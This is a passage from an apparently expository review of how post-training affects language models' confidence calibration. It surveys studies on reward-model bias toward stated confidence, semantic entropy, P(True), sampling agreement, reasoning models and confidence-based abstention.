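In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied stated confidence, which a model writes out as a number. They first asked two pairs of models to answer common-sense questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The versions with only supervised fine-tuning used a fairly wide range of scores, while those trained further, with reinforcement learning in one pair and DPO in the other, mostly gave scores near 10.

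To find out whether reward models could cause this, the researchers used RewardBench, a test set of prompts with a better and a worse response to each. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the responses, drawing high scores at random from 7 to 10 and low scores from 0 to 3. ArmoRM is a reward model for reinforcement learning. Tulu-2-DPO is a chat model, but a DPO model's probabilities can also serve as rewards. The table gives the share of pairs in which each model scored the named response higher:

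| Pair | Response scored higher | ArmoRM | Tulu-2-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better and worse, no confidence added | Better | 92% | 75% |
| Better response, two copies | High-confidence copy | 97% | 60% |
| Worse response, two copies | High-confidence copy | 87% | 59% |
| Better with low confidence, worse with high | Worse | 59% | 36% |

The two copies differed only in the number at the end, so ArmoRM's scores depended heavily on that number even when the response was bad. In the last row, the worse response won in 8% of pairs without the added numbers and 59% with them. For Tulu-2-DPO, the share rose only from 25% to 36%.

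### Changing the reward

Leng and colleagues then tried to remove this bias with two modifications to PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm for the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF.

The first, PPO-M, changes the reward model. The researchers attach both a high and a low confidence score to each response in a set of preference data, then fine-tune the reward model with the loss

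−ln σ(R(better, high) − R(better, low)) − ln σ(R(worse, low) − R(worse, high))

where R is the reward and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The first term raises the reward for high confidence on good responses, and the second raises the reward for low confidence on bad ones. Before this step, their reward model scored the high-confidence copy of a worse response higher in 94% of pairs. Afterward it did so in 38%. Its ability to tell better responses from worse ones was almost unchanged when the responses had no confidence scores.

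The second method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence statement from the response, computes the reward r̂ for what remains, and compares r̂ with a running average r̄ of recent rewards. The final reward is

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5)

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 2. A response worth 3 earns 4 with full confidence and 2 with none, while a response worth 1 earns 0 with full confidence and 2 with none. Overconfidence on a poor response thus becomes costly. The formula is linear in s, however, so it is not a proper scoring rule. The best report is always 0 or 1, depending on whether the expected reward is below or above the average.

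The researchers tested both methods on versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with supervised fine-tuning. They used 20,480 training prompts and added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn ones. The tests covered six datasets of mathematics, science, common-sense and other questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Averaging their results over these 12 combinations gives:

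| Training | Llama ECE | Llama AUROC | Mistral ECE | Mistral AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.387 | 0.560 | 0.369 | 0.560 |
| Plain PPO | 0.355 | 0.562 | 0.369 | 0.548 |
| Plain PPO with requests for confidence | 0.403 | 0.522 | 0.373 | 0.545 |
| PPO-M | 0.315 | 0.564 | 0.299 | 0.559 |
| PPO-C | 0.271 | 0.558 | 0.324 | 0.568 |

Leng and colleagues write that plain PPO worsened calibration, but in the second row average ECE fell for Llama and did not change for Mistral. This may be because the training prompts for plain PPO did not include a request for a confidence score, so the reward model's bias toward high scores could not directly affect training. In the third row the prompts did include this request, and Llama's calibration became worse than before reinforcement learning. On grade-school math problems answered without reasoning, its accuracy was 0.105,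 its ECE 0.895 and its AUROC 0.5. A model that rated every answer 10 out of 10 would produce exactly these figures. The bias can therefore cause extreme overconfidence when the reward model grades responses that include confidence scores, at least in one of the two models, but it explains less about ordinary post-training.

PPO-M had a lower ECE than plain PPO in 23 of the 24 comparisons, and PPO-C did in all 24. Accuracy and ratings in open-ended conversation stayed about the same. The average AUROC hardly changed, so the improvement must come mainly from lower confidence overall rather than better separation of right and wrong answers. With an AUROC of about 0.56, stated confidence would still help little in deciding which answers to check.

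Adding the confidence terms of PPO-M to the DPO loss gave a better result. For a Mistral 7B model already trained with DPO, further training with this loss lowered average ECE from 0.362 to 0.224 and raised average AUROC from 0.558 to 0.633. Ordinary DPO on the same extra data produced about half of the reduction in ECE but less than a quarter of the gain in AUROC. Later researchers have built rewards that depend directly on whether stated confidence matches correctness.

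### Post-training and chat format

People use chat models through a chat format, in which special markers separate the user's messages from the model's. Earlier comparisons generally changed the training and the format together, since base models have no such markers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the two by also giving post-trained models the plain prompt that they used for base models. As before, the ECEs on MMLU cover all four options:

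| Model | Base, plain prompt | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, post-training added 13.1 percentage points to the ECE, and the chat format added another 2.7. Most of the increase therefore comes from the changed weights, and leaving out the chat markers does not remove it. Post-training also raised average accuracy by 3.7 points, but the Brier score got worse in all six pairs, so the gain in accuracy did not make up for the worse probabilities. In each family, calibration worsened less in the larger model than in the smaller one. The size of the loss varied greatly between families, which suggests that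 the details of post-training matter. The comparison cannot identify which details matter, because each developer combined several kinds of training.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers asked the models directly about a proposed answer. They measured confidence in three ways: P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether the answer is correct; stated percentages; and verbal ratings from "very low" to "very high". With all three methods, every post-trained model had a higher ECE than its base model.

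### Answers presented as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that a chat model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They put each of the four answer options in either the model's turn or the user's message, then asked the model how confident it was that the option was correct. Confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, by an average of 0.158 for P(True), 0.181 for percentages and 0.268 for verbal ratings. ECE was also higher, by 0.098, 0.179 and 0.261 respectively.

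Three of the four options are always wrong, so most of these "own" answers were ones the model would not have chosen. Since only one option can be right, a model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the total averaged between 135% and 243% when the user gave the answers, and between 198% and 315% when they appeared as the model's own.

The effect varied in size. When models stated their confidence as a percentage, the difference in confidence was 0.015 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.354 for Qwen3 30B. The effect also appeared on grade-school math problems, TruthfulQA and an open-ended version of MMLU. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed it too, with differences in confidence of between 0.076 and 0.222 on MMLU.

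Sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with users, would produce the opposite result. The researchers suggest that a model treats an answer in its own turn as evidence that it had good grounds for giving it. The wording may also contribute, because some prompts asked about "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other. The experiment did not include base models, so it does not show whether post-training creates the effect. Someone who wants a less inflated confidence estimate can copy a model's answer into a new user message and ask about it there.

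### Where confidence is informative in a chain of reasoning

Many recent chat models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. A confidence signal could help estimate the problem's difficulty before the reasoning, abandon unpromising attempts during it, and choose among finished solutions afterward. Li, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* that the best time to use this signal depends on the type of post-training.

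Three versions of one chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, were trained on the same mixture of math problems. The first learned to reproduce a larger teacher model's correct solutions through supervised fine-tuning. The second learned through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The third learned through on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the teacher's probabilities at each token.

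The paper's confidence signal at each position is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities of the k most probable next tokens. It is high when one token dominates, because the others then have very small probabilities. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31. Because the score is not a probability of being right, it can only rank problems or solutions. The study is therefore about discrimination, although the paper calls it calibration.

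The tests used four sets of math problems, three of them from competitions. The second column below shows how well the score before the first token predicted whether the most common answer would be right. The last two columns give the accuracy of a vote among all the sampled solutions and among the tenth with the highest average scores:

| Further training | AUROC before reasoning | Vote, all solutions | Vote, top tenth |
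|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Reinforcement learning produced the least reliable confidence score at the start of the response and the most useful one at the end. The AUROC at the start was 0.320, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the first-token distribution tended to be more concentrated on problems the model went on to fail. The two AIME sets have only 30 problems each, so their results are noisy, but the AUROC was even lower, 0.255, on the largest set, which has 500 problems.

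The average scores along the solutions help explain the table. After reinforcement learning, right and wrong solutions had almost the same scores at the beginning, then separated once the model had settled on an approach. After supervised fine-tuning, right solutions scored somewhat higher nearly all the way through, so the score was useful for stopping weak attempts early. On the 2024 AIME problems, this cut the number of tokens to 30% and raised accuracy from 18.8% to 26.9%. After on-policy distillation, right solutions scored higher at first but wrong ones scored higher by the end, so an average over the whole solution mixes useful scores with misleading ones.

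Li and colleagues therefore tried using only the informative part of each solution. For the model trained with reinforcement learning, they averaged the score over the last 40% of the tokens, and a vote among the top 5% of solutions reached 63.5% accuracy. For the distilled model, they used the first 60% of the tokens, which raised the accuracy of a vote among the top 10% from 53.5% to 55.0%, still below an ordinary vote. They chose these ranges using AIME 2024, one of the four test sets, but the model trained with reinforcement learning also beat its ordinary vote on the other three. All the models share one starting point and the tests cover only mathematics, so the best ranges may differ for other models or subjects.

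## Ways to obtain confidence from a chat model

A chat program normally shows only its answer, so anyone who wants a confidence for that answer has to measure it. Researchers mostly use five methods:

| Method | Access needed | Extra cost | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer token | Token probabilities | None | How the model divides its probability among listed options |
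| Probability of the whole answer | Token probabilities | None | The chance that the model writes these exact words |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One short query | The model's verdict on a proposed answer |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens | The number the model writes when asked |
| Repeated sampling | Text only | Often 10 or more answers, plus a comparison of their meanings | How often the model's answers have the same meaning |

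Anyone can read token probabilities from an open model, but companies often withhold them for closed ones. Much of the research on commercial chat models therefore uses methods that need only the model's text output.

### Probabilities of tokens and whole answers

The probability a model assigns to its chosen answer letter can serve as a confidence score only when someone supplies the options. This probability is relative to the other options, so a model can give 0.9 to the least implausible of four wrong answers. Post-training tends to inflate the probability further.

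For an answer in the model's own words, the raw probability, which is the product of all the token probabilities, falls as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer gets 0.73 and a ten-token answer gets 0.35, even if they state the same fact. Many researchers therefore use the per-token probability, which is the geometric mean:

per-token probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

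Both answers then get 0.9. But averaging creates another problem, because most tokens in a sentence have little to do with whether it is true. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and writes "Sydney" with a probability of 0.5 and every other token with a probability of 1. If the whole answer is the single token "Sydney", both measures give 0.5. If the answer is a six-token sentence, the raw probability is still 0.5, but the per-token probability is 0.89. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use the per-token version in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, and report that it has worked in some experiments but has "little theoretical justification".

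### Asking the model about its answer

Researchers compute P(True) from the probabilities of the model's two possible verdicts on a proposed answer:

P("True") / (P("True") + P("False"))

If the token probabilities are hidden, the program can ask many times and count the replies, which takes more computation. Farquhar and colleagues also put other sampled answers in the prompt so that the model can compare them with the proposed one, along with up to 20 solved examples. P(True) avoids the problem of wording because it estimates the chance that an answer is correct, not the chance that the model would write it. Its weakness is that the same model answers and judges, and chat models rate an answer more highly when it appears to be their own, as described in the previous section.

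Stated confidence requires the least computation of the methods that work with every chat model. The user asks the model for a percentage or a phrase such as "highly likely", either in the same reply as the answer or afterward. The model generates this statement as text, so it may not match the model's internal probabilities. It may instead reflect patterns learned in training, such as the preference for 90, 95 and 100 that Dai and Wang found. The review *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that prompting alone does not reliably remove overconfidence, but that combining stated confidence with repeated sampling can help.

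### Sampling agreement and semantic entropy

Sampling agreement, the share of repeated answers with the same meaning, gives a confidence for one answer at a time. Semantic entropy, which *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced, describes the whole spread of meanings with one uncertainty score:

semantic entropy = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers with meaning k. Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers that have only three meanings, with six answers in one group, three in another and one on its own. The semantic entropy is

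−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The unit is the nat because the calculation uses natural logarithms. Counting every wording as a separate answer would give ln 10 = 2.30 nats, the highest possible value for ten answers, even though the model's answers clearly favor one meaning.

Sampling agreement is 0.6 in this example, and it would still be 0.6 if the other four answers had the same meaning or four different ones. Semantic entropy would be 0.67 in the first case and 1.23 in the second. Because semantic entropy is not a probability, researchers usually test its discrimination and not its calibration.

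Farquhar and colleagues put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, and they had GPT-3.5 make this judgment. Their main version of semantic entropy weights the answers by probability when token probabilities are available. Discrete semantic entropy, which only counts answers, performed about as well.

The grouping can be too fine. Llama 2 Chat 70B was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program treated these as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. The problem is more serious when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, because agreement is then 1 and semantic entropy is 0.

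### How semantic entropy has performed

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning the model could answer differently if sampled again. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may give the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, on one run and KRAS G12D on the next.

Their main experiment covered six chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five datasets of trivia, biomedical, general and elementary math questions, with 400 test questions from each. The models answered in one sentence. The researchers sampled ten answers at a temperature of 1 to compute the entropy, and one at 0.1 to grade for correctness. The table gives the average AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and dataset:

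| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with alternatives and solved examples | 0.698 |
| Entropy over exact wordings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy's AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. P(True) improved with model size, so it might match semantic entropy in stronger models. Semantic entropy achieved these scores even though the test included consistent errors, which it cannot detect, so arbitrary errors were probably a large share of these models' mistakes.

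A simpler score later did slightly better than semantic entropy. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, argue that a model's uncertainty can be measured by the probability of its single most likely answer. They approximate this with the raw probability of one answer generated greedily, by always picking the most probable next token. On trivia, search and math questions, with six base and post-trained models, this score averaged an AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.707 for discrete semantic entropy from ten samples. It was the best score in 10 of 12 settings with short phrases but in only three of six with full sentences, where the wording adds more noise. It was not the best in any of the three settings for the largest chat model, Llama 3.1 70B.

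Ten samples may also be too few to reveal every meaning. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared discrete semantic entropy from ten samples with a reference value from 100, and found that it was too low on average. They borrowed a correction from ecologists, who estimate how many species a survey has missed from the number seen only once. If n answers have k meanings, f of which occur once, the estimated total is

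k × n / (n − f)

For the groups of 6, 3 and 1, this gives 3 × 10 / 9 ≈ 3.3 meanings. A refined version of the correction brought the entropy closer to the reference for all five chat models on all four datasets. The estimated number of meanings alone flagged wrong answers at least as well as many more complicated scores.

Other work reduces the amount of sampling needed. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian estimation to get more information from each sample. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) predicts semantic entropy from a model's internal activations, which requires access to them but no repeated sampling.

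The computation needed to obtain a confidence score matters most when a small model answers first and passes difficult questions to a larger one. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, found that a discrete form of semantic entropy detected a small model's mistakes on grade-school math problems with an AUROC of 0.871. It also detected mistakes well on artificial arithmetic problems, but there a simple rule based on the number of digits and operations did equally well without running a model, and the entropy added nothing about difficulty that wasn't already visible in the question.

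Their cost formula is demanding even for a good score. Sampling k answers and passing on a fraction r of the questions is cheaper than always using the large model only if

k + r × c < c

where c is the cost of one large-model answer relative to a small-model answer. With ten samples and c = 12, the system saves money only if it passes on fewer than one question in six.

The problem of identical wrong answers, which *Semantic Energy* (2025) also describes, may have grown with post-training. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) found that all ten sampled answers fell into one group on 40% of 790 TruthfulQA questions. On those questions, every score was tied at zero, so the AUROC was 0.5, but the spread of the model's next-token probabilities within an answer still had an AUROC of 0.603. For Qwen3-14B, the share of questions with a single group was 1.0% in the base model and 28.5% in the post-trained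 one.

These rates vary widely with the training recipe and with how answers are grouped. The share was 5.5% for a small Llama chat model and 0.5% for Tülu 3, and a looser grouping criterion raised the 40% to 79%. TruthfulQA is an especially hard test because it tends to produce the consistent errors that Farquhar and colleagues exclude from their claims.

### Stated confidence or sampling

In 2023, simply asking for a number looked like the better method. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), GPT-4, two Claude models and Llama 2 70B Chat on trivia questions, science questions (SciQ) and TruthfulQA. They compared stated confidence with what they call the model's conditional probabilities. Since most of these models did not reveal token probabilities, the researchers estimated them from ten samples grouped by meaning, which amounts to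 sampling agreement. The ECEs for ChatGPT show how much the prompt mattered:

| Method | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling agreement | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| P(True), estimated from samples | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| Stated with the answer, one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Stated with the answers, four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| Stated in a second turn, one guess | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |

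Asking for four guesses, each with a probability, worked best overall, perhaps because the model had to consider alternatives. Asking for one guess and then for its probability in a second turn was hardly better than sampling, and on SciQ it was worse. GPT-4 and Claude 2 also had lower ECEs when they stated confidence along with several guesses, while the results for Claude 1 and Llama 2 were mixed. For ChatGPT, stated confidence was about as good as sampling for deciding which trivia and science answers to reject, so on those questions it mainly improved calibration.

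Matta and colleagues found the opposite in 2026. They tested a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. On 1,500 SimpleQA questions, with 16 sampled answers to each, the results were:

| Method | Root-mean-square calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.778 | 0.559 |
| P(True) | 0.700 | 0.596 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.251 | 0.825 |

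Stated confidence and P(True) were close to 1 for nearly every answer, right or wrong. When the model gave several incompatible answers to a question, it often gave each one a confidence near 1. These confidences should have added up to 1, but their total differed from 1 by an average of 5.1 for stated confidence and 4.1 for P(True).

Question difficulty is one of several differences between the two studies that could explain their conflicting results. A model that always states 0.95 has an ECE of 0.10 if it is right 85% of the time and 0.75 if it is right 20% of the time. In the 2026 study, the Qwen model almost always stated near certainty and had a large calibration error, which implies that it answered only about a fifth of the questions correctly. Tian and colleagues' results show a similar effect. When GPT-4 stated its confidence in a single guess, its ECE was 0.024 on TriviaQA but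 0.350 on TruthfulQA.

The prompt is another likely cause. Matta and colleagues asked for the probability of a single guess in a second turn, the variant that performed weakly in 2023. They also appear to have scored all the sampled answers to each question, while Tian and colleagues scored only the most common one. Scoring all the answers favors sampling agreement, because that method gives low confidence to rare answers, which are often wrong. The two studies also measured calibration error differently.

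The sampling temperature probably does not explain the reversal. Matta and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which makes answers agree more and should have made sampling agreement look more overconfident. The type of model may matter, because a reasoning model can reach a different answer each time it works through a question. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so the two studies do not show that either method is better in general.

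Sampling agreement can also be inconsistent. Matta and colleagues used questions with two steps, such as "Where was the director of this film born?", and compared each with its second step alone, where the prompt supplies the director's name. Anyone who can answer the full question can answer the second step, so coherent confidence scores are never higher for the full question. Sampling agreement gave the full question a higher score on 31.0% of the pairs. Stated confidence did this far less often, but only because nearly all its values were close to 1.

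Some of the violations may be due to chance, since 16 samples give only a rough estimate of each probability. Others may mean that agreement between samples does not measure the probability the model would assign to being right. Rewording a question also changed the agreement between samples by 0.163 on average, although the correct answer stayed the same.

Matta and colleagues also compared a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with Nemotron, a version that Nvidia trained further with RLHF. The calibration error of sampling agreement fell from 0.365 to 0.325, but its AUROC fell from 0.591 to 0.498, no better than guessing. This is weak evidence about RLHF as a whole, because the comparison used only 200 questions and the "before" figures match those the paper lists for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which had already been through post-training.

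### Whether reasoning improves stated confidence

Tian and colleagues found that asking the chat models of 2023 to reason step by step did not improve the calibration of their stated confidence. Models trained to reason at length, however, seem to be better calibrated than ordinary chat models. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same base models, using six datasets of factual and reasoning questions. They report that the reasoning model was better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. The exact count is uncertain because the published tables give identical figures for two of the six reasoning models, probably by mistake.

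On TriviaQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 had an ECE of 0.029 and an AUROC of 0.777, while its non-reasoning counterpart had 0.084 and 0.675. Their accuracies were nearly the same (82.4% and 81.4%), so the improvement did not simply come from answering more questions correctly.

Yoon and colleagues then edited the reasoning of another model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, to find out which parts mattered. They removed one element at a time and asked for the answer and confidence again. On TriviaQA the results were:

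| Reasoning given to the model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the passage assessing its confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedges such as "I think" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking hurt calibration most, even though accuracy stayed at about 73%. Removing the hedges made the model more overconfident but improved its ranking of answers, because it then gave 95% confidence mostly to right answers and 65% mostly to wrong ones. Ordinary chat models improved when the prompt included three examples of this exploratory style, and one model's expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029.

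More reasoning did not always help. When Yoon and colleagues forced models to keep reasoning by adding "Wait," to the end of their reasoning, calibration did not necessarily improve. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash's average overconfidence about statements from climate reports rose from 6 to 21.3 percentage points as its reasoning budget increased from 0 to 384 tokens. However, the model was predicting how confident the experts behind each statement had been, rather than judging its own answer.

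*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked at questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. From the lowest level to the highest, ECE rose by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. Longer reasoning thus increased confidence in these wrong answers, but the selection leaves out every question on which longer reasoning corrected a mistake. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting was worse calibrated than simpler models on questions from prediction markets. The paper's explanation is that a long chain of reasoning may collect arguments for the model's first guess. According to *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026), a model's stated confidence may also reflect how fluent the preceding reasoning is.

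By contrast, *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that longer reasoning chains were associated with both lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, especially in the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The study let the models determine the length of their chains, and models probably write more on harder questions, so it does not show how extra reasoning affects accuracy or confidence on the same question.

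These results are compatible if reasoning helps by leading a model to consider alternatives, and extra length alone doesn't help. Even then, stated confidence remains too high on difficult questions. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B rarely gave a confidence below 55%, and its ECE was 0.195 on a set of factual questions where it got only 49% right.

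## Whether confidence predicts a correct answer

Even if a chat model's confidence is always too high, it can help someone with limited time choose which answers to check, as long as it is lower for wrong answers. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested whether it is lower for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, which have one correct option and are answered with a single letter. The 2025 journal version covers 15 chat models: 13 open ones from the Falcon, Llama, Mistral, SOLAR and Yi families, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

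The questions came from five benchmarks: ARC-Challenge (school science questions), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text), WinoGrande (choosing which of two people or things a sentence refers to), MMLU and TruthfulQA. The researchers took up to 6,000 questions from each, 21,407 in all, and put every question to every model in two different wordings. Both wordings included an instruction to reply with a letter and a period, without any explanation.

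The models always generated their most probable next token. A program then searched each reply for the first option letter followed by a period and recorded the model's probability for that letter as the confidence. If it found none, the program looked for an option letter without a period. If that failed too, which happened in 0.4% of replies, the program counted the answer as wrong and set the confidence to zero.

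### Accuracy, ranking and calibration

Most of the models were clearly overconfident. Many gave probabilities above 0.95 to groups of answers of which only 60% were right. The table shows eight of the 15, with figures averaged over the five benchmarks and two wordings:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.4% | 0.525 | 0.078 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.4% | 0.569 | 0.322 |
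| Mistral 7B | 56.3% | 0.642 | 0.384 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.1% | 0.597 | 0.255 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.5% | 0.756 | 0.221 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 | 0.224 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.8% | 0.833 | 0.092 |
| GPT-4o | 86.6% | 0.842 | 0.167 |

More accurate models generally had a higher AUROC (r = 0.81 across all 15 models). Calibration error had almost no correlation with accuracy (r = −0.07, p = 0.81). Plaut and colleagues found much the same result in an earlier version of the study with 14 models, where the correlation with accuracy was 0.83 for AUROC and −0.21 for calibration error (p = 0.47).

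Part of the link between accuracy and AUROC is unavoidable. Falcon 7B barely did better than guessing, and no confidence score can predict which guesses will be correct. But the link also holds among the more accurate models, and most models' confidence did help predict whether their answers were correct. In 132 of the 150 combinations of model, benchmark and wording, the AUROC was above 0.5 by more than chance could plausibly explain. The three least accurate models accounted for 15 of the 18 exceptions.

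The evidence that calibration does not improve with accuracy is weaker. With only 15 models, a measured correlation of −0.07 is compatible with a true value from about −0.56 to 0.46. The result also depends heavily on Falcon 7B, which had the lowest accuracy and the lowest calibration error. Without it, the published figures give a correlation of −0.39, which would suggest that more accurate models are better calibrated but could still be due to chance.

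Comparing individual models shows more clearly that two models can be similar in calibration but not in how well their confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones (AUROC), or the reverse. Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B had similar accuracy and AUROC, but Llama 3.1 had less than half the calibration error. SOLAR was as accurate as GPT-3.5 Turbo and not much worse calibrated, but its confidence was far less useful for finding mistakes.

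The average AUROC also varied by benchmark. It was 0.719 on ARC-Challenge but only 0.579 on WinoGrande, although the models were not unusually inaccurate on WinoGrande. WinoGrande's questions were designed to mislead, which Plaut and colleagues suspect explains the low average. GPT-4o still reached 0.783 on that benchmark.

### How the ranking survives overconfidence

Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model like Model B from the first section, which gives 0.9 to every right answer and 0.8 to every wrong one. Real chat models are less tidy, but post-training can have a similar effect when it sharpens all the probabilities by the same factor. The RLHF model that Kadavath and colleagues tested needed a temperature of about 2.5 to correct it. Suppose a calibrated model chooses between two options, and training then multiplies its logits by 2.5:

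| Confidence before | Confidence after | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.996 | 0.90 |

If the four groups are equally large, the ECE rises from 0 to 0.15. The AUROC stays at 0.67 because the order of the groups doesn't change. Answers with a confidence of 0.97 are correct less than 97% of the time, but still more often than answers with a confidence of 0.89.

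Plaut and colleagues compare their results with those of Kadavath and colleagues and conclude that post-training distorts a model's uncertainty information without erasing it. They could not measure how much of it survives because they had no AUROC from before post-training to compare with. They had left out base models, many of which would not reply in the required format.

### When a model should abstain

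An application can use confidence to withhold answers that are likely to be wrong. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer costs c points. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the expected score from giving it is

p − c(1 − p) = (1 + c)p − c

This is above zero, and therefore better than abstaining, when

p > c / (1 + c)

A calibrated model should therefore answer when its confidence is above 0.5 if a mistake loses 1 point, above 0.67 if it loses 2, and above 0.9 if it loses 9. Nobody has to test the model first, because its confidence equals p.

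With an overconfident model, the same rule accepts too many answers. In the sharpened example, an answer with a confidence of 0.67 has a 57% chance of being right. With a penalty of 2 points, giving that answer loses 0.29 points on average. The right cutoff for this model is 0.85, the confidence at which two thirds of its answers are right. Such a cutoff exists as long as accuracy rises with confidence, but finding it requires questions with known answers.

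Plaut and colleagues used 20 of them. They picked the questions at random, tried different thresholds and kept the one with the highest score. The table shows points per 100 questions on the remaining questions at a penalty of 2, along with the result of choosing the threshold on half of all the questions:

| Model | Always answers | Threshold from 20 questions | Share withheld (20 questions) | Threshold from half the questions |
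|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | −111.8 | −5.7 | 89.9% | −0.1 |
| Mistral 7B | −31.0 | −5.0 | 41.8% | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.5 | 27.9 | 45.6% | 28.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.5 | 52.0 | 15.6% | 53.8 |
| GPT-4o | 59.9 | 61.4 | 2.2% | 66.1 |

The gains of the two weakest models mean little, since a model that never answers scores zero. GPT-3.5 Turbo's gain is meaningful because its final score was far above zero. With a penalty of 1 point, accurate models benefited little. GPT-4o rose from 73.2 to 73.5 and Llama 3 70B stayed at 56.8, presumably because few of their answers had less than a 50% chance of being right.

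Twenty questions are also a small sample for choosing an accurate model's threshold. GPT-4o gets about 13% of its answers wrong, so a sample of 20 contains fewer than three mistakes on average, and the threshold depends on which mistakes are included. The researchers happened to find a better threshold for GPT-4o, with a score of 65.8, using only ten questions.

### Newer models

Plaut and colleagues predicted that, under current post-training methods, confidence will get better at identifying correct answers as models become more capable, but calibration will not improve. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) provide a partial test in *Know When You're Wrong*, using five open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GLM-4 families. On four classification tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option divided by the total probability of all valid options. On three free-form tasks, they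 used P(True), with "Yes" and "No" as the possible verdicts.

HellaSwag appears in both studies. In the table, the figures for the Llama models, SOLAR and GPT-4o come from Plaut and colleagues, and the others from Xie and colleagues:

| Model | Accuracy on HellaSwag | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 63.1% | 0.698 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.9% | 0.700 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.9% | 0.817 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 79.2% | 0.635 |
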